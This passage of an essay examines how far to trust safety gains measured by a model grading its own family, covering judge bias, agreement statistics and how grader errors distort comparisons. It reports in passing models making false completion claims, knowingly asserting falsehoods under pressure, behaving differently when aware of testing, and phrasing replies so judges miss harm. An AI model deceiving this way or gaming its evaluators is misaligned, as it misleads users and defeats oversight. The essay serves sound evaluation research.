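# How far to trust safety gains that a model family grades itself

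## What it means for a model family to grade itself

Before releasing a new language model, AI developers test how truthful it is, how ethically it behaves and how well it resists misuse. Other language models now do much of the scoring. Such a grader, or judge, compares the tested model's output with a question or a written standard and returns a verdict. Often the grader and the tested model belong to the same model family, meaning models from one developer that share a lineage of training data, methods or weights, such as the Claude, GPT, Gemini, Llama or Qwen models. Same-family grading is cheap and quick, but models with a common origin may have the same blind spots, so a grader may pass an error that it would have made itself.

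A recent example is Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which describes Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 and the tests run on them. The two are versions of one model that differ only in their safeguards. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 was "somewhat more honest" than the company's earlier models. It less often claimed to have finished tasks it had not, flattered users less, and made up fewer details about the files and requests it was given. These findings rest on transcripts of several thousand test sessions. Claude Mythos 5, an earlier model in the same family, scored the transcripts. Mythos 5 and a variant of it had also run the sessions.

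### From prompts to a score

Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for engineers, defines the usual terms for the parts of such a test. A task is a single test with set inputs and criteria for success. A trial is one attempt at a task, and a transcript is the complete record of a trial. The harness is the software that runs everything and adds up the results. The grader scores some aspect of what happened.

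The Mythos 5.1 audit starts from about 2,100 scenario descriptions, most of them handwritten. An investigator model turns each description into a live test. It writes the system prompt (the standing instructions a business would give the tested model), plays the user, invents or connects tools, and can rewind the conversation to try another approach. The audit uses two investigators, for a total of about 4,100 investigations of each tested model.

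The judge then reviews each transcript using a rubric of several dozen dimensions. One of them, "false completion claims", covers cases where the model calls a task complete or verified when it is not. Another, "user deception", covers intentional, unprompted deception. The judge scores nearly every transcript on every dimension, with a maximum score of ten, so even a conversation about personal finance gets a score for harmful sexual content. The published figure is the average across all investigations. Since that average depends on the mix of scenarios, Anthropic treats the scores as useful mainly for comparing models. It publishes a 95% confidence interval with each score, but the interval reflects variation between investigations, so it does not widen if the judge is too lenient on all transcripts by the same amount.

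Verdicts can also be combined by counting how many reach a cut-off. Anthropic did this for one measure of the successor model, Mythos 5.2, which it released on 9 November with *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The measure was of whether the model internally treated a situation as a test and let that shape a choice. As cheema (2026) notes in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, Anthropic counted the share of transcripts that a judge model scored 6 or higher out of 10, which was 43% for Mythos 5.2 and 35% for Mythos 5.1. If the judge gives a transcript a 5 instead of a 6, the transcript drops out of the count, whereas an average would hardly change.

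The grading described so far scores one output at a time. A grader can also compare two answers to the same question and pick the better one. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) describes the trade-off. Comparisons can pick up differences that single scores miss, but the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of models. Six models make 15 pairs, and 24 make 276. Single scores scale better but are less stable, because they tend to shift when the judge changes. A score from last year's system card is therefore a poor baseline for this year's unless the same judge graded both models.

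When a judge compares two answers, their order can also affect the verdict. Zheng and colleagues showed judges two very similar answers and then swapped them. GPT-4 gave the same verdict both times in 65% of cases, and the first Claude model in only 24%. Their remedy was to ask twice, once in each order, and count a win only if the same answer won both times. Those judges are long obsolete, but the precaution takes only one extra call per pair.

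### Degrees of overlap

The grader and the graded model overlap most when a model grades its own outputs. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) call this self-evaluation, where the same underlying model writes the text and, under a different prompt, judges it. The bias to look for is self-preference, a model's tendency to score its own outputs above others that people consider equally good. The Mythos audit probably includes some self-evaluation. Anthropic compared Mythos 5.1 with Mythos 5 and other models, and if the same judge read every transcript, as a fair comparison requires, then Mythos 5 also graded its own.

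When Mythos 5 grades Mythos 5.1, the two are different models from the same family, so the worry is family preference, a grader's tendency to favor models from its own family. Anthropic found a small bias of this kind in Mythos 5.1, which scored transcripts 0.1 points higher out of ten when the prompt named Claude as the author.

A developer may also train a classifier to make a single judgment, such as whether a text is harmful. How much this classifier has in common with the tested model depends on how the developer made it. A classifier that starts from the same weights as the tested model still has at least one independent source of judgment if it learns from thousands of human verdicts, but not if it learns from a sibling model's verdicts.

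The overlap between a grader and the model it tests is hardest to see from outside when it comes through training data. The grader may have written or selected examples that the tested model learned from, which gives the model practice in producing what the grader approves of. This can happen even when the two models come from different companies. Anthropic lists "synthetic data generated by other models" among the training material for Mythos 5.1. If Mythos 5 was one of those models, it both helped train Mythos 5.1 and graded it. A held-out judge therefore has to come from another family and have played no part in training, selecting or tuning the model it grades.

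### What the scores measure

How much any of this matters depends on how much judgment the grader has to supply, and that varies with the kind of score.

Truthfulness tests usually come with an answer key. The best known is *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021), which has 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a common misconception. For example, when asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the largest GPT-3 model replied that you will have seven years of bad luck. An answer counts as truthful if it asserts nothing false, so "No comment" passes, and the researchers scored informativeness separately. Each question has true and false reference answers and a supporting source. In the multiple-choice version, the reference answers determine the score without a grader. When the model answers in its own words, a person or program has to judge whether the answer matches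 the key. The key also contains errors. Two outside researchers disagreed with 6 to 7% of the reference answers, though Lin and colleagues suspected that the outside researchers were sometimes mistaken.

The Mythos 5.1 card shows that honesty and truthfulness can diverge, as can two measures of honesty. MASK tests whether a model under pressure contradicts the belief it states without pressure. Mythos 5.1 did worse on this test than other recent Claude models. When steered by a system prompt, it would write that the moon landing was faked while noting in its private reasoning that the claim was false. On a closed-book test of factual knowledge, it did about as well as Mythos 5. The audit's finding of greater honesty is compatible with both results, because its "user deception" score measures deception that nobody asked for, but a reader who saw only "more honest" would not expect either result.

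There is rarely an answer key for checking ethics scores. In one of Anthropic's audit scenarios, a user who has come to depend heavily on the model over many simulated months asks it to make major life decisions. Mythos 5.1 declined and pointed the user towards a therapist and the people in their life. Most readers would probably approve, but no reference answer settles whether the reply deserves an 8 or a 6 for supporting the user's autonomy. Some of the audit's dimensions refer the judge to Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of the values it trains its models to have, so the standard and the judge come from the same company. An exception is BBQ, a set of 58,492 multiple-choice questions about social bias, which has an answer key and can be marked with a few lines of code.

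Robustness here means resistance to people who want help with something harmful. It is usually measured by the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the model complies. A typical item might ask for a convincing phishing email, framed as a scene in a novel. The grader has to decide whether the reply would actually be useful to a fraudster, which can be hard because some replies open with a refusal and then supply the email, while others sound willing but contain nothing usable. *HELM Safety*, by Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, uses five benchmarks as a standard safety test of 24 models. Only one of them, BBQ, has an answer key. The other four, including the jailbreak benchmark HarmBench with its 321 unsafe prompts, rely on a language model for scoring.

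### How models came to do the grading

Model grading began as a substitute for human labour. For their published results, Lin and colleagues read and labelled every free-form answer themselves. Because this took so much work, they also offered other researchers an automatic grader, GPT-judge, a small GPT-3 model trained on about 22,000 answers marked true or false. About 6,900 of these were their own reference answers, and the rest were human-labelled answers from the tested models. GPT-judge matched human verdicts on 90 to 96% of answers from models it had not seen in training. Most of the models it graded were GPT models or close imitations, so this was same-family grading from the start. When the researchers trained it only on answers from GPT-type models, it still matched human verdicts on 90% of answers from UnifiedQA, a model outside the family with a different design and different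 training data.

Two years later Zheng and colleagues did without the special training. They instructed GPT-4, a general-purpose model, to act as judge, and compared its judgments with people's on 80 two-part questions and with votes from a public website where users compare chatbots. It agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other. That result did much to make the method respectable, but it concerned which answer people liked better, and GPT-4 was far less reliable on matters of fact. In 20 trials on mathematics questions it accepted a wrong answer 14 times, which fell to three when it was given a reference solution. It could solve at least one elementary problem unaided, but was misled by the wrong answers it was judging. Zheng and colleagues also saw GPT-4 favour its own answers, with a win rate 10% higher than human judges gave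 it, and the first Claude model do so by 25%. GPT-3.5 did not favour its own, and they had too little data to settle whether the bias was real.

Anthropic describes human graders as the gold standard but slow and expensive, and model graders as scalable but in need of calibration against people. For example, a person who spent ten minutes on each investigation in the Mythos audit would need about 680 hours, or seventeen working weeks, to read the transcripts for a single model, and the audit covers several models. Ten minutes is also an optimistic figure, because one investigation can hold dozens of conversations.

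Those reasons would apply equally to another company's model. The audit's design suggests why a developer prefers its own. Some sessions contain copies of Anthropic's internal code and records of its staff at work, and others probe for help with biological weapons. Few companies would want to send either to a competitor. The tested model is also unreleased, and outside grading would give a competitor thousands of samples of its behaviour before launch. The audit also uses a helpful-only investigator, a variant without safeguards that is well suited to playing a malicious user. These are practical obstacles to using another company's model, and they don't make a model family's grading of itself more accurate.

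### Measuring agreement with people

The standard way to check a grader is to have people label some of the same outputs and compare the verdicts. Developers and researchers most readily quote raw agreement, the share of outputs on which the verdicts match. This figure is a poor guide when bad outputs are rare, as they usually are in safety tests.

Suppose a person and a grader each review 1,000 outputs. Each flags 50 as bad, but only 20 outputs are on both lists.

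| | Grader flags | Grader passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human flags | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| Human passes | 30 | 920 | 950 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The grader and the person agree on 940 of the 1,000 outputs, or 94%, but the grader missed 30 of the 50 that the person considered bad. If the person's labels are right, the grader's sensitivity, the share of truly bad outputs that it flags, is 40%. Its specificity, the share of acceptable outputs that it passes, is about 97%. Nearly all of the agreement comes from outputs that both considered acceptable.

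Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that chance would give:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement, and p_e is the agreement expected if each rater flagged the same number of outputs as before but chose them at random. In the example, both would flag the same output with probability 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025, and both would pass it with probability 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.9025. So p_e is 0.905, and kappa is (0.94 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about 0.37, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. A grader that never flagged anything would have a kappa of 0, even though its raw agreement would be 95%, more than the real grader's 94%.

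The same problem affects one of GPT-judge's figures. It matched the researchers' labels on 89.5% of the answers from the human volunteer who took TruthfulQA, but 94% of those answers were true, so a rule that called everything true would have done better. By contrast, the 80% agreement that Zheng and colleagues reported is stronger than it looks. If two verdicts are equally common, chance agreement is 50%, so 80% gives a kappa of 0.6.

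Kappa depends on how common bad outputs are as well as on the grader's accuracy, which matters when comparing an old model with a safer new one. Against a perfect human grader, a grader with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity has a kappa of 0.85 if half the outputs are bad, 0.61 if 5% are bad, and 0.25 if 1% are bad. Raw agreement rises from 92.5% to 95% over the same range. At 1%, only about one in seven of the grader's flags is correct. A low kappa on a very safe model therefore doesn't necessarily mean the grader is worse, so anyone checking a grader should also ask for its sensitivity and specificity.

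Kappa handles two raters, so for larger panels researchers often use Krippendorff's alpha. It compares observed with expected disagreement, accepts any number of raters and allows missing labels. It can also weight disagreements by size, which suits a ten-point rubric because a 3 against a 4 then counts much less than a 3 against a 9.

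## When a grader's errors cancel out of a before-and-after comparison

A reported gain is the difference between the new model's score and its predecessor's. If the grader is too lenient by the same amount on both, the leniency cancels out, just as a bathroom scale that reads two kilograms heavy still shows correctly how much weight someone has lost. Showing that a grader is biased therefore doesn't prove that a gain is false. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) note in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that a bias that is constant across models also leaves their ranking intact. But they add that the bias can depend strongly on which model the judge is scoring.

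### From true failures to a score

Suppose a model produces 1,000 outputs, and careful human reviewers would call 200 of them bad. The grader has a sensitivity of 90%, so it flags 180 of the bad outputs and misses 20. Its specificity is 95%, so it wrongly flags 40 of the 800 acceptable outputs. It flags 220 outputs in all, so the measured failure rate is 22%, while the true rate is 20%.

Write p for the true failure rate, q for the observed one, and Se and Sp for sensitivity and specificity. Then:

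q = p·Se + (1 − p)(1 − Sp)

The first term counts the failures that the grader catches, and the second counts its false alarms. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, derive the same formula for correct answers instead of failures. Collecting the terms in p gives a more useful version:

q = (1 − Sp) + p·(Se + Sp − 1)

In this example, false alarms produce a score of 5% even when no outputs are bad, and the score rises by 0.85 points for every point of true failure. With these numbers, false alarms and missed failures cancel out when a third of the outputs are bad. The grader overstates the failure rate below that level and understates it above. An imperfect grader can therefore make a safe model look worse than it is and an unsafe one look better, even if its error rates are the same for both.

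### Equal errors shrink a gain

If the grader has the same sensitivity and specificity on both versions, the floor disappears from the comparison:

q_old − q_new = (Se + Sp − 1)(p_old − p_new)

Statisticians call the factor Se + Sp − 1 Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that flags good and bad outputs equally often. As long as J is positive, and apart from sampling noise, the measured change has the right sign, is never larger than the true change, and is zero when nothing has changed. If the new version cuts the true failure rate from 20% to 10%, the measured rate falls from 22% to 13.5%, a drop of 8.5 points instead of 10. With a much worse grader, whose J is 0.5, the measured drop would be 5 points.

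Relative improvements shrink further, because false alarms raise both scores. In this example the true rate halves, but the score drops by only 39%. The effect is severe when failures are rare. If the true rate falls from 1% to 0.5%, the same grader gives scores of 5.9% and then 5.4%, so a halving looks like a cut of about 7%.

Average rubric scores behave similarly. *Play Favorites* (Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues, 2025) models a judge's score as the human score multiplied by a slope, plus a constant for the judge's general leniency and separate bonuses for its own outputs and those of other models in its family. In a before-and-after comparison, the constant cancels, and a slope below 1 shrinks the gain just as J does.

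All this assumes that the error rates stay equal, and a consistent grader doesn't guarantee that. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026), which traces the algebra back to a 1954 paper by Bross, distinguishes a grader that treats both versions alike on each task from one whose overall error rates are the same for both. Suppose half of the old version's 200 failures are blatant and half are subtle, and the grader catches all the blatant ones and 80% of the subtle ones. Its sensitivity is 90%. The new version also fails 200 times, but with 40 blatant failures and 160 subtle ones. The grader now catches 168, and the score falls from 22% to 20.8%. This looks like a small gain, but the new version fails just as often, and the grader treats each kind of failure exactly as before.

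### Changing errors can invent a gain

The distortion is larger when the new version's style hides failures from the grader. Suppose the true failure rate stays at 20% but sensitivity drops from 0.90 to 0.60. The grader now catches 120 of the 200 failures and raises the same 40 false alarms, so the score falls from 22% to 16%. The developer would report that failures had fallen by more than a quarter, although the true rate had not changed. The true rate could rise to almost 31% before the score returned to 22%.

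*Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (Crayton, 2026) gives the general rule that the error in the difference between two scores equals the difference between their errors. In the example, the old version's score is two points too high and the new version's is four points too low, which accounts for the whole six-point gain.

For a very safe model, changes in the grader's specificity matter more than changes in its sensitivity, because nearly all the outputs are acceptable. Suppose 1% of outputs are bad in both versions, but the new version no longer repeats alarming phrases from the user's request, which raises the grader's specificity from 95% to 98%. The reported failure rate falls by about half, from 5.9% to 2.9%, because the grader flags fewer acceptable outputs.

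A change in the grader's errors can also hide a real gain, if the new version's failures are easier to spot. Medical researchers face the same problem when a test works better in one group than in another. In simulations from *Addressing misclassification bias in vaccine effectiveness studies with an application to Covid-19*, a vaccine looked better than it was when the test missed more infections among the vaccinated, and worse when it missed more among the unvaccinated.

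High overall accuracy offers little protection against a misleading comparison. In the example where sensitivity falls, the grader agrees with the human reviewers on 94% of the old version's outputs and 88% of the new version's, and many developers would accept either figure. Dorner and colleagues prove that if a judge agrees with the truth at a rate r for each of two models, agreement alone guarantees the right ranking only when the models' true scores differ by more than 2(1 − r). At 90% agreement, that threshold is 20 percentage points, far more than the usual gap between successive versions.

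Crayton found such a distortion in practice, between prompts rather than between model versions. Crayton asked six models about films, cities and scientists that do not exist, then followed up in different ways and counted unsupported claims. The automatic scorer's F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, was 0.916 out of 1, but its false-alarm rate ranged from 2.6% under one prompt to 33.3% under another. By its count, expressing confidence that the model knew the answer raised unsupported claims by 9.3 points over a neutral follow-up. On the same responses, a second language model used as the reference put the rise at 2.3 points, too small to distinguish from zero. Each false-alarm rate rests on a few dozen responses, and the reference was not human, so the study is better evidence that two scorers can disagree about an effect than of which scorer was right.

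### How a shared family can change the errors

Using a grader from the same family as the model does not by itself make the grading errors change from one version to the next. If Mythos 5 misses a certain kind of false claim, and two versions of Claude make that kind of claim equally often, it misses the same number of failures in both. A false gain appears when the newer version's failures shift from kinds the grader catches to kinds it misses, and same-family grading makes that shift easier in several ways.

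If a new version learns from text that the grader wrote, it may pick up the grader's mistaken beliefs, and so replace errors that the grader would flag with errors that it accepts. The grader's errors would then not cancel out of the comparison. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that models often share mistakes. It compared 71 models from one leaderboard on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, against 33% by chance. After allowing for the models' accuracy, coming from the same company raised this rate by about two points on that leaderboard and nearly seven on another.

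Shared beliefs can also lower the new version's score. When it corrects a mistake that the grader still makes, the grader marks the right answer wrong. Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the key for grading the others, and found that judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially related ones, and underrated more accurate models. Dorner and colleagues prove that in the extreme case, where several models know everything the judge knows and more, the judge ranks them in exactly the reverse order of accuracy on questions with two possible answers, because every extra right answer is another disagreement with the judge. An older model that grades a better-informed successor is partly in that position.

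Style matters most for harmful requests. If a developer trains a new version to open its replies with concern and caveats, and the grader, trained in the same habits, treats that tone as a sign of safety, the grader will find it harder to catch harmful content later in the reply. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) warns that a model may look robust because its way of responding leads judges to miss harmful replies. It cites an experiment by Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant in which an apologetic opening alone shifted judges' preferences by up to 98%. But the paper's own human labels can't be used to measure how often judges miss harm, because the labellers read only replies that an automatic judge had already flagged.

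With ethics scores, the grader and the new model may share a standard that other people reject. If a company believes its models should steer troubled users firmly towards professional help, and trains both models accordingly, outside reviewers might find many of the replies paternalistic and count them as failures. The grader would pass them while applying its rubric correctly. Spiliopoulou and colleagues suggest that models with common training data or design may share an "evaluation lens", which would make this kind of error hard to detect from inside the family.

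Developers can also select for the grader's errors without meaning to. Suppose a company has ten candidate versions, all with a true failure rate of 20%, and the grader's sensitivity to their failures ranges from 80% to 95%. Their measured failure rates range from 20% to 23%. The company releases the candidate with the lowest measured rate, the one whose failures the grader is worst at catching. Training a model against the grader's verdicts repeats this selection many more times, and Li cites earlier work in which the grader's score kept rising after true quality had begun to fall.

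### Comparisons with rival families

A grader that favours its own model family can still be used to compare a new model's safety with its predecessor's, as long as it favours both equally. Claiming that the model is safer than a competitor's requires the stronger assumption that the grader does not favour its family at all.

Suppose a grader catches 75% of failures by models in its own family and 90% of failures by a rival, and wrongly flags 5% of safe responses from either. If a new version in the family cuts the true failure rate from 20% to 10%, the measured rate falls from 19% to 12%. The grader understates the improvement but gets its direction right. A rival with a true failure rate of 20% has a measured rate of 22%, so the old version appears three points safer than a rival that is equally safe.

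The predecessor in the comparison may also be the grader, as Mythos 5 probably was for some of the transcripts in Anthropic's audit. In Spiliopoulou and colleagues' model, the old version then gets the bonus a judge gives its own outputs, while the new version gets only the bonus a judge gives its relatives. If the first bonus is larger, the audit understates the improvement.

A judge can favor its own model family over a more accurate rival. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) had Qwen2.5-72B mark free-text answers without an answer key. It marked 71% of the smaller Qwen2.5-7B's answers correct, against 67% for Llama-3.1-70B. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, scored with a key, Llama led by 51% to 41%. Across nine judges, models whose mistakes resembled the judge's own received higher scores, even after the researchers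 controlled for accuracy. This included similar models from other families, and models' mistakes became more alike as the models improved. Choosing a judge from another company therefore removes only part of the problem.

However, a judge does not always favor models from its own family. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared Gemma 3 with Qwen 2.5 on biology questions, where Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate. A Gemma 4 judge put Gemma 3 behind by 11.5 points, close to the 12.7 points when the judge was Mistral Large, which belongs to neither family. The Gemma judge was much worse at telling right answers from wrong ones for Gemma 3 (Youden's J of 0.18) than for Qwen (0.53).

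Li describes a case that looks like family preference but may not be. GPT-6 Sol judged retail customer-service conversations and rated GPT-4o 17.8 points above Claude 3.5 Sonnet, although GPT-4o was nine points worse when scored by the state of the shop's database. When the judge rejected conversations in which Claude had succeeded, nearly a third of its reasons cited a rule against using a tool and addressing the customer in the same turn. Claude broke that rule in every conversation, but the database check did not test for it. GPT-5 mini, another OpenAI judge, leaned against GPT-4o.

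### How large the changes are

We can use the algebra to calculate how a score will be distorted only if we know the grader's sensitivity and specificity for each version. Those numbers have to come from human labels, or some other trusted standard, on outputs from both versions. The same labels can then help to correct the scores.

Li's main experiment shows how much a judge's sensitivity to failure can vary between coding agents, with software tests as the standard. Three judges, Gemini 3.5 Flash, GPT-5 mini and GPT-6 Sol, assessed fixes that 35 agents had written for 250 software issues. GPT-6 Sol caught 98% of one agent's bad fixes and 31% of another's. On the same issues, judges missed bad fixes from the more capable half of the agents 21 to 26 percentage points more often than those from the less capable half. A drop in sensitivity from 0.90 to 0.60 is therefore within the observed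 range, although two successive versions of a model usually differ by less than the two halves of this group.

Li also compared 20 pairs of successive versions. The judges' errors changed detectably between versions in 32 of the 60 combinations of judge and pair. If the judges had treated both versions alike on each task, that would have happened in about 1% of combinations. On average, the changes in error added 6.8 points to the new version's apparent improvement, while ordinary errors shrank it by about four, so the judges overstated progress by 2.8 points. The tests are imperfect too. GPT-5.5, a separate model, disagreed with the test result for 23% of the sampled failures that most of the judges had accepted, though no more often for capable agents than for weak ones.

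Some individual errors were much larger than the average. When a coding agent moved from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to a successor running at high effort, and its software also changed, the share of issues it solved fell by 0.4 points. Grading by GPT-5 mini showed a rise of 8.0 points, and grading by GPT-6 Sol showed a rise of 9.6. Neither judge is a Claude model, so errors this large can occur even when the judge and the model it grades come from different families. Experiments are needed to measure how much error a shared family would add when one Claude model grades another's honesty and no test suite can check the result.

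## Experiments on whether models favour their own family's answers

Early experiments on self-preference used news summaries. Panickssery and colleagues had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and a small Llama 2 model summarise articles from two news collections that also included human-written summaries. They then showed each model its own summary beside another and asked, in separate prompts, which was better and which it had written. The prompts did not say who had written either summary.

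The models favoured their own summaries. If GPT-4's summaries were better than GPT-3.5's in 60% of cases, for example, GPT-4 should prefer its own 60% of the time and GPT-3.5 should prefer its own 40% of the time, for a total of 100%. In the experiment, the total was above 100% for every pair of models, so at least one model in each pair was overrating its own work.

Panickssery and colleagues found that GPT-4 picked out its own summaries with 73.5% accuracy. Further training on 500 articles raised the accuracy of GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 above 90%, and their self-preference rose roughly linearly with it. Versions trained instead to pick the longer summary or the one with more vowels showed the same relationship between accuracy and self-preference. The researchers took this as initial evidence that models prefer their own text because they recognise it, though a third factor, such as a familiar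 style, could still produce both the recognition and the preference. They acknowledged that the experiment had no independent measure of which summaries were better, and later researchers have tried to add one.

### When a preference is deserved

A model that writes better answers than its rivals should prefer its own, and *Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows how easily this can be mistaken for bias. Qwen2.5-72B and Llama-3.1-70B answered 500 general requests, then judged each other's answers against their own. Qwen preferred its own answers 52.3% of the time, while Llama preferred Qwen's 50.0% of the time. Three models from other families preferred Qwen's answers 54.5% of the time. By that standard, Qwen underrated itself by about two percentage points and Llama overrated itself by 4.5. Without the outside judges, Qwen would have looked slightly biased towards its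 own answers.

Any measurement of self-preference needs a standard of quality that does not come from the judge. The three-model panel is only a rough standard, since it agreed with people on 74 of the 100 comparisons they also judged.

Spiliopoulou and colleagues used human scores instead. They gave 596 question-answering and summarisation prompts to nine models from the Claude, GPT, Llama and Mistral families. Three trained people scored each of the 5,364 answers on six qualities, including helpfulness, factual correctness and faithfulness to the source text. The nine models then scored the same answers. The researchers used the regression described earlier to estimate the bonuses each judge gave to its own answers and to those of other models in its family.

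GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored their own answers higher than the human scores could explain. GPT and Claude judges also favoured other models in their own families. For example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised the scores of both Claude 2 and Claude 3 Sonnet. But Llama and Mistral judges showed no family preference, and Llama 3 8B marked its own answers down, mostly on faithfulness.

The bonuses were small in absolute terms, but a bias of that size can reverse the order of two good models. Most average scores lay between 0.90 and 1, and the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o was about 0.02, roughly the size of the bonus a judge gave itself. For the GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the bonus was larger on factual correctness than on most other qualities, which is a reason for caution about self-graded claims of truthfulness.

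The human scores are the weak point of this design. All three raters agreed 81% of the time, but Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement, averaged only 0.28 because most answers were good and most scores were high. If a judge detects real differences in quality that the raters miss, the regression counts them as bias. When Spiliopoulou and colleagues replaced the human scores with scores from models in other families, the main results held. Careless raters are therefore a less likely explanation for the effect, though models could share preferences that people lack.

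### When a judge cannot tell

Even with a correct standard of quality, a judge that votes for its own wrong answer to a hard mathematics question over a rival's correct one may be favouring itself, or it may be unable to tell which answer is right. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, separated these explanations by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question, while keeping the rival's correct answer. If the judge votes for the substitute as often as it voted for its own answer, authorship made no difference.

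This check covered four earlier experimental designs and 37,448 comparisons. On average, 89.6% of the self-preference that the original methods would have reported also appeared when none of the answers being compared was the judge's own. With the check applied, about half of the individual results were no longer statistically significant.

On one of the two collections of news summaries, GPT-4 gave an average of 49% of its vote to its own inferior summaries and 67% to other models' inferior ones, so by this measure it was biased against itself. The result rests on only 59 summaries, and GPT-5, another GPT model, decided which ones were inferior. That makes it too weak to establish that bias, but it does undermine the earlier finding.

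The check removed the least apparent self-preference on truthfulness. On TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions, three small judges from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families gave between 29% and 38% of their vote to their own inferior answers. After the researchers subtracted the vote for other models' inferior answers, between 9 and 12 percentage points remained. The standard was again a panel of language models, and the answers were those Chen and colleagues had published.

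The 89.6% figure is less reassuring about same-family grading than it first appears. The substitutes came from any model that had failed the same question, apparently including the judge's own relatives. If so, and if the judge favours its relatives, the check would count some of that preference as uncertainty. The check also covers only questions on which the judge's own answer lost. On those questions, the judge may treat all models alike and still help its family, if related models tend to fail where it fails. An outside judge with different weaknesses would catch more of those failures.

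### Comparing judges instead of candidates

Family preference is easier to isolate when several judges grade the same answers. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) studied four families of open models: Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5. A judge from each family compared answers from every pair of families on 194 prompts, in both orders, making 9,312 judgments in total. No judge graded its own answers, so any favouritism towards its family had to be towards another model in that family.

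The table shows the average share of votes that each family's answers received. The second column of figures follows from the first, because each judge's vote shares for the four families must average 50%.

| Family | Vote from its own family's judge | Average vote that judge gave the other families | Average vote from the other three judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 62.0% | 46.0% | 54.4% |
| Llama | 54.2% | 48.6% | 50.9% |
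| Gemma | 54.3% | 48.6% | 45.9% |
| Yi | 49.7% | 50.1% | 42.1% |

Comparing a judge's scores for its own family with its scores for other families does not separate bias from answer quality. The Qwen judge looks heavily biased on this measure, with a gap of 16 points, and the Yi judge looks unbiased. But the other judges also rated Qwen's answers highest and Yi's lowest. The Qwen judge's gap therefore partly reflects better answers, while the Yi judge gave its own family's weak answers an average score.

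Comparing judges on the same answers gives a different result. Each judge scored its own family's answers higher than the other three judges did. The difference was 7.6 points for both Qwen and Yi, 8.4 for Gemma and 3.4 for Llama, with an average of 6.7.

The algebra shows why the first method fails. Write the vote that judge j gives candidate family c as

P(j, c) = 0.5 + b_c + γ_jc

where b_c is the general strength of the candidate and γ_jc is whatever is peculiar to that combination of judge and candidate. For a family f, comparing candidates under one judge gives (4/3)(b_f + γ_ff), which mixes strength with favouritism. Comparing judges on one candidate gives (4/3)γ_ff, and the strength term disappears. (The factor of 4/3 comes from comparing one family with the average of three others.) In the data, the first measure tracked the families' general strength almost perfectly, with a correlation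 of 0.95.

A judge could still favour its own family's answers because they have merits that other judges miss. To check this, Awuni and colleagues added the verdicts of two human annotators on 248 comparisons. The family effect estimated by their regression barely changed, from 0.370 to 0.382 in log-odds. Human agreement was only moderate (kappa 0.48), so the annotators could also have missed small differences in quality.

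The size of the lift is less certain than its direction. In 55% of pairs, the judge picked a different winner when the order of the answers changed. Awuni and colleagues counted those pairs as ties, which cancels a simple preference for the first answer but also hides any family preference in them. Across 72 reasonable ways of analysing the data, the lift ranged from 3.9 to 23.1 points. Leaving out the Qwen judge cut the lift to 3.7 points.

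### Familiar text

Awuni and colleagues also measured a possible cause. Judges may overrate text that is easy for them to predict. A language model assigns a probability to each successive token, or piece of a word, so researchers can calculate how predictable an answer is to a given judge. The typical token had a probability of about 50% in answers from the judge's own family and about 25% in answers from other families.

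Adding predictability to the regression reduced the same-family coefficient by 61%, from 0.299 to 0.116. This does not mean that predictability causes 61% of the favouritism, because coefficients in this type of regression can shift for technical reasons when a variable is added, and a common cause could make an answer both easier to predict and more highly rated. The measurement also used only the first 400 characters of each answer.

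Experiments that change the style of the answers give some further support. Chen and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite two models' answers in a single "attractive" style, with little change to the content. The rewriting reduced the amount by which the basic version of Llama-3.1-8B overstated its own win rate, relative to the panel, from 18.7 points to 7.2. For Llama-3.1-70B, the overstatement fell from 3.3 points to 1.4. Rewriting makes the text less familiar, but it also removes clues to who wrote it, so the result is consistent with models favouring either text they find predictable or answers they recognise as their own.

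Hiding names and other clues to authorship should help remove the bias if judges favour answers they recognise as their family's. It would do little if they favour text that is predictable to them, because a judge can do that without any information about the author. Predictability could also make the bias grow from one version to the next. A new model that learns from an older model's text would probably become more predictable to the older model, whose bias would then no longer cancel out of a before-and-after comparison. None of these experiments tested whether this happens.

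### Checklists

Safety audits often give a judge specific criteria to check, which might seem to leave less room for favouritism than choosing between two answers. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) tested this with 12 judges and yes-or-no criteria that a program can verify. The criteria were formatting instructions, such as "no commas", and 5,685 software tests for 177 programming problems. For the software tests, each judge had to say whether a piece of code would pass.

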